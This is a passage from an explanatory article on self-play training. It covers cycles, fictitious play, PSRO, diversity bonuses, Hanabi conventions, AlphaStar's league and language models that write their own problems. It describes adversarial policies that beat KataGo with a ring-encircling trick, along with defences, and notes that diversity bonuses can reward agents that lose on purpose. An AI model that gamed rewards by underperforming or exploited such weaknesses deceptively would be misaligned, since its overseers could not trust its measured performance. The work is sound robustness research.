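where α sets the scale of the ratings. To the extent that this formula describes a game, an agent that beats its latest copy more than half the time has a higher rating than that copy, and so an advantage over all the earlier, weaker copies as well.

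Self-play also provides opponents of the right strength, because a recent copy stays close to the agent's own level. In the Elo formula, a small improvement changes the agent's chance of winning, p, in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 against an equal opponent but only about 0.01 against one the agent already beats 99% of the time. The same improvement therefore changes the win rate about 25 times less against the weaker opponent, which leaves the agent with little to learn from.

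Chess and Go players take turns and can see the whole board, so perfect play requires no randomness, and an agent can become very strong by improving a single way of playing. But in rock-paper-scissors, a clever opponent can beat any predictable player. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker and the video game StarCraft.

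### Positions that self-play never reaches

An agent can also have gaps in a perfectly transitive game, because training corrects it only in positions that its own games reach. Suppose a position arises only if the opponent makes three particular moves, and the agent's policy gives each a probability of 5%. A copy of the agent will then make all three once in 8,000 games. If training lowers the probabilities to 1%, it will make all three once in a million games. But an opponent who makes these moves on purpose can reach the position in every game.

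In positions that its copies rarely reach, the agent still chooses a move by extrapolating from positions it has practised. The move may be good, but little or nothing in training has tested it. If it is bad, the agent's results against its copies don't suffer, because such positions rarely come up. The recommender in the two-item example had the same problem with an item it had stopped showing. These gaps help to explain how a very strong Go program can lose to play that its copies would almost never have chosen.

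Training against a well-chosen mixture of opponents can still leave gaps in an agent's practice. In a zero-sum game, the ideal mixture is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent trained against equilibrium strategies may be unprepared for parts of the game that no such strategy reaches. They therefore guarantee every stored policy a minimum chance of being the opponent. With 20 policies and an exploration setting of 0.2, each has at least a 1% chance. This adds practice only in positions that the stored policies reach.

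### Arbitrary conventions

Suppose two partners must each choose one of four landmarks without communicating, and both score 1 if they choose the same one. An agent that trains with a copy of itself may begin with a slight preference, choosing the fountain 28% of the time and each of the other three landmarks 24%. Choosing the fountain then earns 0.28 on average and any other landmark earns 0.24, so training strengthens the preference until the agent always chooses the fountain. Always choosing any other landmark would have scored just as well in self-play.

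With its copy, the agent now scores 1 every time. A second agent, trained separately, may have settled on the bridge. If each agent settles on one of the four landmarks at random, the chance that they agree is one in four. Their expected score is 0.25, the same as if they chose at random in every game. Researchers can detect the problem through cross-play, which means testing an agent with partners it did not train with.

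Narrowing from self-play is less of a problem in two-player zero-sum games. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) notes that optimal policies in these games are interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents. Two perfect chess players don't need to agree on an opening beforehand the way drivers need to agree on which side of the road to use.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes training each agent with a partner whose interchangeable options have been shuffled. In the landmark game, the agent's fountain might be its partner's bridge in one game and the partner's tower in the next. A fixed preference for the fountain then succeeds only a quarter of the time, so training no longer rewards it.

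"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates this with a game in which two players score only if they pull the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 in training, but strangers who each pick one of the nine at random average only 0.11. With other-play, agents choose the tenth lever because it is the only one that cannot be swapped with another when equivalent levers are shuffled, and they score 0.9 even with partners they have never met.

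Other-play requires developers to know in advance which options are interchangeable. It also can't help if nothing distinguishes one option from the rest. With four identical landmarks, agents trained this way agree only a quarter of the time. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) make this point with five cards in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They address the problem by letting each agent see what its partner is paying attention to for seven steps before they choose, so the two can agree during the game.

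According to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), agents trained to avoid conventions fail to coordinate with partners that use them. For example, an agent with no preference between left and right would drive badly in a country where everybody already keeps left.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, addresses cycles by having each player respond to the average of the opponent's past play. In self-play, this means drawing opponents with equal probability from all earlier copies, which is the δ = 0 setting in the first section.

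The rows of the table show when an agent that starts with rock in rock-paper-scissors switches to another move. Each new copy plays the best response to the average of all earlier copies. If two moves are equally good, the agent keeps its current one.

| Copies so far | Rock, paper, scissors | Next move | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 0 | Scissors | 0.50 |
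| 10 | 1, 3, 6 | Rock | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10, 3, 6 | Paper | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10, 15, 6 | Scissors | 0.16 |
| 46 | 10, 15, 21 | Rock | 0.13 |

The agent still goes from rock to paper to scissors, but it stays on each move for longer, and the average of its copies approaches an even mix. The latest copy always plays a single move, so its exploitability stays at 1. Developers must therefore use the average, for example by picking a stored copy at random before each game.

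Exploitability falls slowly, since halving it takes about four times as many copies, and it is still 0.008 after about 10,000 copies. Many of the copies are duplicates, such as the 15 between the last two rows that play scissors.

*Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) states that fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in potential games. In a potential game, a single function tracks what each player gains by changing strategy. A generalised version of fictitious play allows approximate best responses, as long as the errors shrink to zero over time.

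Games in which all players share the same reward are potential games, so the guarantee covers the landmark game. In that game, an agent that starts by choosing the fountain will keep choosing it forever. This is an equilibrium, but it doesn't help the agent coordinate with a partner who has settled on the bridge.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that chooses training opponents based on how stored policies perform against each other. For two players, the training loop works as follows.

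1. Start with a small population of policies, such as one that moves at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and enter their average scores in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game in which each player picks a policy, and calculate how often to pick each one. The usual choice is a Nash equilibrium of this smaller game.
4. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with these probabilities, until it is close to a best response.
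5. Add the new policy to the population, and return to step 2 until no new policy can beat the mixture.

Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods differ only in step 3. Always picking the newest stored policy gives the simplest form of self-play, and picking all stored policies equally often gives fictitious play. If the method uses an exact equilibrium and exact best responses, it is the earlier double oracle algorithm.

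Zhang and colleagues illustrate double oracle with rock-paper-scissors. The population starts with rock, and the best response adds paper. When only rock and paper are available, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next best response is scissors. Once the population contains all three policies, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response can beat it. Double oracle therefore reaches this equilibrium with three policies, while fictitious play only approaches it.

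The exploitability of the calculated mixture is 1 with rock alone, still 1 with rock and paper, and 0 with all three. In other games it can rise from one round to the next. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead measures the exploitability of the best mixture the population could produce. With rock and paper, this mixture plays paper two-thirds of the time and has an exploitability of 1/3. Adding paper therefore improved the population, although the exploitability of the equilibrium calculated in step 3 stayed at 1.

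Yao and colleagues prove that this measure never rises under PSRO and reaches 0 after finitely many rounds in finite two-player zero-sum games. The proof assumes exact best responses, but reinforcement learning finds only approximate ones. The algorithm can also need a very large number of rounds, because in the worst case it has to add every strategy in the game, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

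More players make the table much larger. With 50 policies per player, it has 2,500 entries for two players and 6.25 million for four. Equilibria are also harder to calculate outside two-player zero-sum games, and Lanctot and colleagues warn that the new policies can then overfit to one particular equilibrium.

An agent with low exploitability can still have a narrow range of skills. In rock-paper-scissors, an even mix of the three moves breaks even on average against any opponent, so it gains nothing from one who always plays rock. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of adding a move that always forces a draw. This makes the equilibrium trivial to find, and an agent could stop there without learning anything else about the game.

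### Rewarding a diverse population

Balduzzi and colleagues want the population to cover more of the game. They measure its "effective diversity" by

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0),

where pᵢ is the share of policy i in the equilibrium. The sum counts only wins, and only between policies that the equilibrium uses, so a policy earns nothing for losing in an unusual way. Rock, paper and scissors together score 1/3. If one policy beats all the others, the diversity is 0.

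To increase this measure, they train each policy in the equilibrium only against those it beats or draws with. Rock, for example, trains against rock and scissors. Training against paper, which beats rock, would make it more like scissors, and the population would lose variety.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins between three areas and whoever puts more coins in an area wins it. With the same amount of training, the method's populations beat those from fictitious play and ordinary PSRO. The final agent from self-play did worst. But when the researchers counted all of its earlier copies as a population, self-play slightly outperformed fictitious play and ordinary PSRO, so much of its disadvantage in this game came from discarding old copies.

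Perez Nieves and colleagues describe a game in which training that ignores a policy's weaknesses fails. The game adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that scores 0.4 against each of the other three, so the best policy is to play it every time. Ordinary PSRO finds it easily, because it averages 0.4 against an even mix of rock, paper and scissors, while each of those averages 0. But if rock trains only against rock and scissors, playing rock averages 0.5 and the fourth strategy only 0.4. The same happens for paper and scissors, so the population never discovers the fourth strategy. Adding it would also lower effective diversity from 1/3 to 0, because one policy would then beat all the others.

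Developers of StarCraft agents reportedly found it more important to correct weaknesses than to build on strengths. One measure of diversity estimates how many distinct patterns of results a population of agents contains. In tests on tens of games, PSRO with this measure added was no more exploitable than existing methods, and in most games it was less exploitable.

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes behavioural diversity, which concerns the positions a policy reaches and its moves there, from response diversity, which concerns its results against different opponents. Neither guarantees the other. In a maze, for example, two very different routes may lead to the same exit, and one different turn can change the result completely.

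Their method rewards both. For behavioural diversity, they train a neural network to predict the outputs of another, fixed network in situations the population has already encountered. The prediction error is usually larger in unfamiliar situations, so they add it to the new policy's reward, which directly encourages the policy to visit positions that earlier copies rarely or never reached.

The main objection to diversity bonuses is that a policy can be different without being useful. Many bonuses reward a policy for adding a new pattern of results to the population. Yao and colleagues prove that adding new patterns is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a population less exploitable, and warn that such bonuses may train agents to lose in order to produce different results. For example, if a population contains rock and paper, a new policy that resigns at once counts as diverse because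 no mixture of rock and paper produces its results. Adding it leaves the population's exploitability at 1/3, while adding scissors would lower it to 0.

Yao and colleagues instead reward a new policy for behaving differently from every mixture of the existing ones. They prove that their algorithm has found a Nash equilibrium if it converges, and that expanding the range of possible mixtures never makes the population more exploitable. But expanding the range may not make the population less exploitable either. The policy that resigns would still earn a bonus for being different, and only its poor score would count against it.

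If the diversity bonus has too much weight, training can select a weaker policy over the best response. Suppose the best response scores 1 and adds no diversity, while another policy scores 0.8 and has a diversity of 0.5. With a weight of 0.2, training selects the best response, by 1 to 0.9, but with a weight of 0.5 it selects the weaker policy, by 1.05 to 1. Huang (2024) argues in *Conflux-PSRO* that such bonuses can easily produce populations that favour diversity over performance, even where diversity is unnecessary.

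## Experiments on agents trained by self-play in games

Playing against copies of itself rarely exposes the gaps in an agent's training, so researchers test it with other players. In competitive games, they train a new opponent to search for its weaknesses. In cooperative games, they pair it with partners it has never trained with.

### An attack on a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned the game by self-play. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations before each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

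Wang and colleagues built an adversary, a second program trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. It could place stones and pass, like any other player. The researchers did not use KataGo's internal weights, but they could run its network on any position, and the adversary's search did so to predict KataGo's replies. Since the adversary began by playing at random, it first faced an early version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or to one that searched more.

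The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the rule in place. This adversary needed about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it beat KataGo both with and without the rule.

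| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Second adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an adversary's 72% win rate at that setting means KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.44. It may be higher, because a better adversary may exist.

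The weakness concerns groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

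The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best humans, but it plays Go badly and loses to most amateurs. Strength in Go is mostly transitive, but these results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, that includes a superhuman player.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the same kind of attack to beat several other leading Go programs.

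### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different version of the ring.

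Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against freshly trained adversaries.

1. Added positions. KataGo's developer kept adding examples of the attack, so that networks from December 2023 and May 2024 had at least a year of such training.
2. Repeated rounds. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and went through nine such rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
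3. A different network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play.

In the table, "relative compute" is the adversary's training compute as a share of the compute behind the program it attacked.

| Defence | Visits per move | Relative compute | Adversary's win rate |
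|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Repeated rounds | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Repeated rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Repeated rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

These figures depend on the number of visits. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits against the program from the repeated rounds won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The adversary that attacked the vision transformer also used more than four times as much compute as its target. The transformer had itself received little training, although it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

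Most of the successful adversaries used some form of the ring. The exception was the first in the table, which led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo had planned to take the stones back, but that would have repeated an earlier position, which a rule of Go forbids.

The nine rounds of training made the program harder to attack but worse at ordinary Go. The original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when each used 4,096 visits. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries but was still vulnerable to new ones, even though people would find the new adversaries' rings of stones no harder to deal with than the earlier ones.

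Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs lack diverse training and defences that carry over efficiently from one attack to another. They suggest, but did not test, training against many more attacks or using methods that build up a population of opponents, such as policy-space response oracles. The newest KataGo network in their study dates from May 2024, so the figures don't show how robust later versions are.

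### Whether self-play caused the weakness

One explanation is that KataGo's copies rarely built and attacked such rings, so self-play rarely corrected KataGo's judgement of them. The history of the weakness fits this explanation. The second adversary also beat a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, so the remaining three-quarters of self-play did not remove the weakness. Adding ring positions to the training games then stopped the original adversary within months.

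However, a lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation. KataGo remained vulnerable after more than a year of training on ring positions, and the program from the repeated rounds had played 18% of its recent games against adversaries that used them. A person who understands one ring can deal with the others, but these networks apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general principle. A network that generalised better would need fewer examples, so it is hard to tell how much of the vulnerability comes from too few examples and how much from poor generalisation.

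KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness came from the convolutional network, which might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local procedure that fails for large groups. But a program that used a vision transformer, a very different network, had the same weakness, which counts against this explanation. The transformer program lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never played against it before. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

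The original adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any training against them. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and should win almost no games against superhuman programs. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo therefore share a weakness with the program the adversary was trained against. All three use self-play, tree search and deep neural networks, so the transfer tests cannot show which of these is responsible.

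Neural networks can fail in this way without any feedback loop. Image classifiers learn from fixed collections of photographs, yet small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture can make them misclassify it. Tseng and colleagues therefore leave open whether the cause is the kind of self-play training that these Go programs share or deep learning in general.

They also cite a network that combines convolution with a transformer. It was more robust to ring positions than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. By their account, it had learned from existing games instead of its own self-play, which would suggest that an agent can have the weakness without training against itself. But some of those games came from other Go programs, which may have passed on the weakness.

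A direct test would be to train the same network twice, once against copies of itself and once against varied opponents, until both versions were equally strong at ordinary Go, and then attack each using the same amount of compute. Neither study of KataGo includes this comparison, but experiments on StarCraft come closer to it.

### AlphaStar's league

In the video game StarCraft II, two players build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of what the other is doing. Its strategies form many cycles, which ordinary self-play handles badly. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company DeepMind trained an agent called AlphaStar in a "league" of opponents.

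The league had three types of agent. All of them first learned to imitate recorded human games. They then trained by reinforcement learning and regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league as opponents.

- Main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played against the whole league, including their own current versions, and met past opponents more often the more games they lost to them.
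- Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters played against all past members of the league, to find weaknesses that many of them shared.

If three stored opponents beat a main agent in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, choosing them in proportion to these rates makes the agent play them in 60%, 30% and 10% of the training games chosen this way. It therefore practises most against the opponents that beat it most often. An exploiter can specialise in a single trick without being a good all-round player, much like the adversary that beat KataGo, and the main agents then have to learn to beat that trick. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the version that imitated humans, so that they would find new tricks.

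The full league had three main agents (one for each of the game's races), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. It trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's parts in a smaller version with one map and one race. The first test varied only the choice of opponents. The rating measures strength against a set of test agents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever of its past versions it did worst against, averaged over training.

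| Opponents in training | Rating | Worst win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally often | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The agents in the first and last rows have almost the same rating, but the one that played only its current version had lost much more of its ability to beat older versions. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that training against the latest copy itself causes narrowing, and ratings alone would not have revealed it. Playing all past versions equally often prevented most of the forgetting, but it made the agent much weaker for the same amount of training.

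Adding the exploiters improved both measures in a second test. The main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters, and to 1,824 with league exploiters as well. A measure of how well the whole league performs against other leagues rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. Some of the league's improvement may come from the exploiters' own play, but that would not explain the main agents' higher rating.

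Data from human games made an even larger difference. Without it, the agent's rating was 149. An agent that only imitated humans reached 936. Adding reinforcement learning raised the rating only to 1,020, but also penalising the agent for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and making it follow strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. Vinyals and colleagues explain that random exploration is very unlikely to discover a strategy that requires thousands of precise steps. For example, an agent that is good with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, so ordinary training discourages it from continuing. AlphaStar's success therefore depended on information from outside the self-play loop as well as on a better choice of opponents.

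In anonymous online matches, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players. During training, it also became better at beating agents it had not trained against, which followed specific human strategies. But the matches did not measure how well a person could exploit AlphaStar after playing it repeatedly. KataGo also looked unbeatable in ordinary games until Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat it. The AlphaStar study reports no comparable attack on the finished agents.

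Training a league also takes a lot of computation. Each of AlphaStar's twelve learning agents used 32 specialised chips throughout the 44 days. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to build a similar league that generated data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from it at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed.

### Simpler pools of opponents

Smaller experiments have tested whether varied opponents help without a full league. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained agents for duels in the video game Blade & Soul. They gave three agents different rewards to produce aggressive, balanced and defensive styles. The aggressive agent lost points for taking a long time and for keeping its distance.

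Oh and colleagues trained two versions of three agents, each with a different style. In one version, all three agents drew their opponents from a shared pool of past copies, so each met all three styles. In the other, each agent met only its own past copies. They then tested both versions of each agent against opponents of the other two styles. These opponents came from the separate pools, and neither version had met them before.

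| Style | Shared pool | Separate pools |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 64.8% | 64.7% |
| Balanced | 79.6% | 72.1% |
| Defensive | 75.3% | 56.5% |
| Average win rate | 73.6% | 64.4% |

The two versions had the same rewards and the same amount of training, so the difference probably comes from the variety of opponents. The aggressive agent did not benefit from this variety. Oh and colleagues suggest that its constant attacks force every opponent to fight back, so it sees much the same situations whatever the opponent's style. The aggressive agent trained on a shared pool did best against professional players, winning 11 of 12 games, while the balanced agent won 5 of 12 and the defensive one 5 of 10.

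*TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) trains agents to play simulated eleven-a-side football against a simple pool of their own saved versions. The agents first play 80% of their games against the most recent versions and 20% against older ones. Later, they play against the whole pool, with opponents sampled according to their strength. TiZero raised win rates by over 30% compared with earlier systems, but it also used a new learning algorithm and increasingly difficult practice scenarios, so the gain cannot be credited to the pool alone.

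### Conventions in Hanabi

Cooperative games have no opponent to exploit a narrow policy, but a new partner may fail to understand it. Researchers often study this in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and work together to play the cards of each colour in order.

Because hints are scarce, agents do better if they give them extra meanings. Two copies of an agent might learn that a hint about red means "play your newest card", whatever that card's colour. An agent from a separate training run may use a hint about blue to mean the same thing, so when agents from the two runs are paired in cross-play, they misread each other's hints.

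Hu and co-authors tested their other-play method in Hanabi by shuffling the game's interchangeable colours between partners during training. Agents trained this way scored higher with independently trained partners than ordinary self-play agents did. In preliminary tests, they also scored higher with human partners.

This result supports the view that arbitrary conventions are part of the problem, because shuffling colours removes conventions that depend on colour without changing the rules. But it cannot remove conventions based on something else, such as the order of cards in a player's hand.

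### Partners written by a language model

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (*POPGEN*, 2026) first examined how varied a population of ordinary self-play agents is. One of their games is a version of the four-landmark game from the previous section, in which two agents must meet. They ran five experiments, each with four policies trained from different random starting points, and had every policy play 20 games with itself.

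Individual policies were narrow, as theory predicts. Thirteen of the 20 each met at a single landmark every time, and the other seven each used only two. The five groups of four policies did not make up for this. When the researchers counted each policy's favourite landmark, only one group covered all four, and in another group all four policies favoured the same one. On average, a group covered 2.8 landmarks.

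Chance alone would produce an average very similar to the one Teiletche and colleagues describe as a collapse. If four policies each pick one of four landmarks at random, they cover 2.73 landmarks on average and all four only 9% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that training several agents from different starting points is an unreliable way to get a varied group, but it does not show that separate runs are drawn to the same landmark.

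In the second game, Overcooked, two chefs fetch onions, put them in a pot, cook soup, fetch a dish and serve. The self-play policies spent 80% of their recorded actions fetching onions and putting them in the pot. Serving made up 0% of the actions of all 20 policies, after rounding. The agents could also earn rewards for intermediate steps without finishing a soup. Part of this narrowness may therefore come from the rewards or from too little training, rather than from conventions between copies of the same agent.

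PopGen, proposed by Teiletche and colleagues, replaces these partners with programs written by a language model. The model first describes many ways of playing, such as a chef who specialises in bringing onions to the pot, then selects the best descriptions and writes a program for each. Another model watches each program play, and if it doesn't behave as described, the first model revises it. Finally, a new agent is trained by reinforcement learning to cooperate with the finished programs, practising more with those it does badly with.

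Teiletche and colleagues compared this agent with agents trained on other groups of partners. One group came from ordinary self-play and another from CoMeDi, which rewards each new partner for using a convention that does not fit the existing ones. The researchers tested all the agents with four new hand-scripted partners. The table gives average rewards over five runs, with standard deviations.

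| Training partners | Landmarks, average | Landmarks, worst partner | Overcooked, average | Overcooked, worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.01 ± 0.25 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 63 ± 65 | 0 ± 0 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 ± 0.39 | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 86 ± 31 | 11 ± 1 |
| PopGen | 1.70 ± 0.56 | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 121 ± 59 | 31 ± 45 |

A successful meeting at a landmark is worth 2 points, so the average scores mean that the agent trained with self-play partners met its new partners about half the time, while the PopGen agent met them about 85% of the time. PopGen had the highest averages, but its lead over CoMeDi was small compared with the variation between runs. In Overcooked, the CoMeDi agent did much better than the PopGen agent with the two partners that only fetched dishes and served soup, scoring 141 to PopGen's 53 with one of them.

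These comparisons don't isolate the effect of variety, because the programs also contain a language model's knowledge of how people might play. Another Overcooked experiment, by Teiletche and colleagues, comes closer because it always trained agents with eight partners but varied how many of them were different. With only one or two different partners, every agent failed completely with at least one of the new partners. Adding a fourth raised the average reward by 34%, and adding more brought little gain. Four kinds of partner may be enough because Overcooked has only a few roles to divide up.

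The new partners were also computer programs with simple habits, such as only filling the pot. PopGen's training partners are similar programs, which may give it an advantage in this test. Human players change roles, make mistakes and adapt to their partner. Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the method with people.

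## Language models that train on problems they write themselves

Since 2025, researchers have adapted self-play to mathematics and programming by having language models write their own problems. The same model acts as a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. The proposer gets the highest reward for problems that are hard but not impossible for the solver, so the problems should get harder as the solver improves. Behaviour can narrow in this loop because the proposer can keep writing the same few kinds of problem and the solver can settle on fewer answers and methods.

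### Two ways to check an answer

In chess, the rules determine who has won, but a newly written problem has no answer key. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets the answers by running code. A single model both writes and solves the problems.

1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and a request for a different one. It writes a short Python program and an input.
2. A computer runs the program. If the program works, its output becomes the correct answer.
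3. The same model, now as the solver, sees the program and the input and tries several times to predict the output.
4. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct prediction, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of correct predictions, but it is 0 if all or none were correct.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise both rewards, and the cycle starts again.

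Other problems give an output and ask for an input that produces it, or ask for a program that fits several examples. Two models with 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) gained an average of 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics tests, although all their self-play problems were about code.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use mathematics problems written in ordinary language, which a computer cannot simply run. The proposer and the solver start as copies of one model and then train separately, each staying fixed while the other learns. The solver answers every problem ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the proposer's reward is

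1 − 2|p − ½|,

which is 1 when half the answers agree and 0 when they all do. The proposer also loses reward for writing many similarly worded problems in the same batch. After this training, it writes 8,000 problems. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agreed, and the solver earns a reward of 1 whenever it gives the most common answer.

### How agreement can reinforce an error

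Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15, but the solver gives 12 on 60% of its attempts and 15 on the rest. In a majority vote over ten attempts, 12 wins 63% of the time, 15 wins 17%, and they tie 20%. Training will usually reward 12, so the solver will give it even more often. If answers were checked by running code instead, training would reward 15 every time.

If the solver had produced 15 on 60% of its attempts, the same vote would usually have strengthened the correct answer. Voting therefore strengthens whatever answer the solver already tends to produce. This raises test scores as long as the most common answer is usually right, and makes answers less varied whether or not it is.

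The most common answer becomes less reliable as training goes on. According to VentureBeat, 79% of R-Zero's majority answers were correct in the first iteration, but only 63% were by the third, when checked against a stronger language model.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested the two kinds of reward directly. Their solver predicts the output of programs written either in Python or in a very simple language the researchers invented, whose programs always give one definite result. In some runs, a filter admits a program only if it works and gives the same output twice. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training. Ranges cover runs with different proposer rewards.

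| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correct output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct output | Off | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement gave Python answers that agreed almost completely after about 200 training steps, but almost none were correct. With the filter, rewarding agreement worked nearly as well as rewarding the correct output. An agreement check therefore need not lead to false consensus if every problem has a clear answer.

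Using agreement as the reward, Pu and colleagues also let some rejected programs through the filter. Letting in 5% of them widened the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind collapsed only when the filter let in 40%, so developers who watched only test scores would have noticed the trouble late.

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more than the choice of reward. But their proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, without Absolute Zero's rule that unsolvable problems earn nothing. The proposer can therefore earn the highest reward by writing a program with an unpredictable output. This may explain part of the collapse in the unfiltered Python runs, including those that rewarded correct outputs.

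R-Zero has no comparable filter. It rejects problems on which fewer than three answers agree, which removes some badly worded ones, but disagreement alone doesn't show whether a problem is badly worded or just hard.

### Proposers that repeat themselves

R-Zero improved quickly and then declined. Huang and colleagues measured the average mathematics score of three sizes of the Qwen3 model after each iteration.

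| Parameters | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first iteration, and the largest model was the last to peak. Wrong answer labels or repetitive problems could explain the later decline. Variety matters, since removing the penalty for similarly worded problems lowered the largest model's best score from 49.1 to 45.8.

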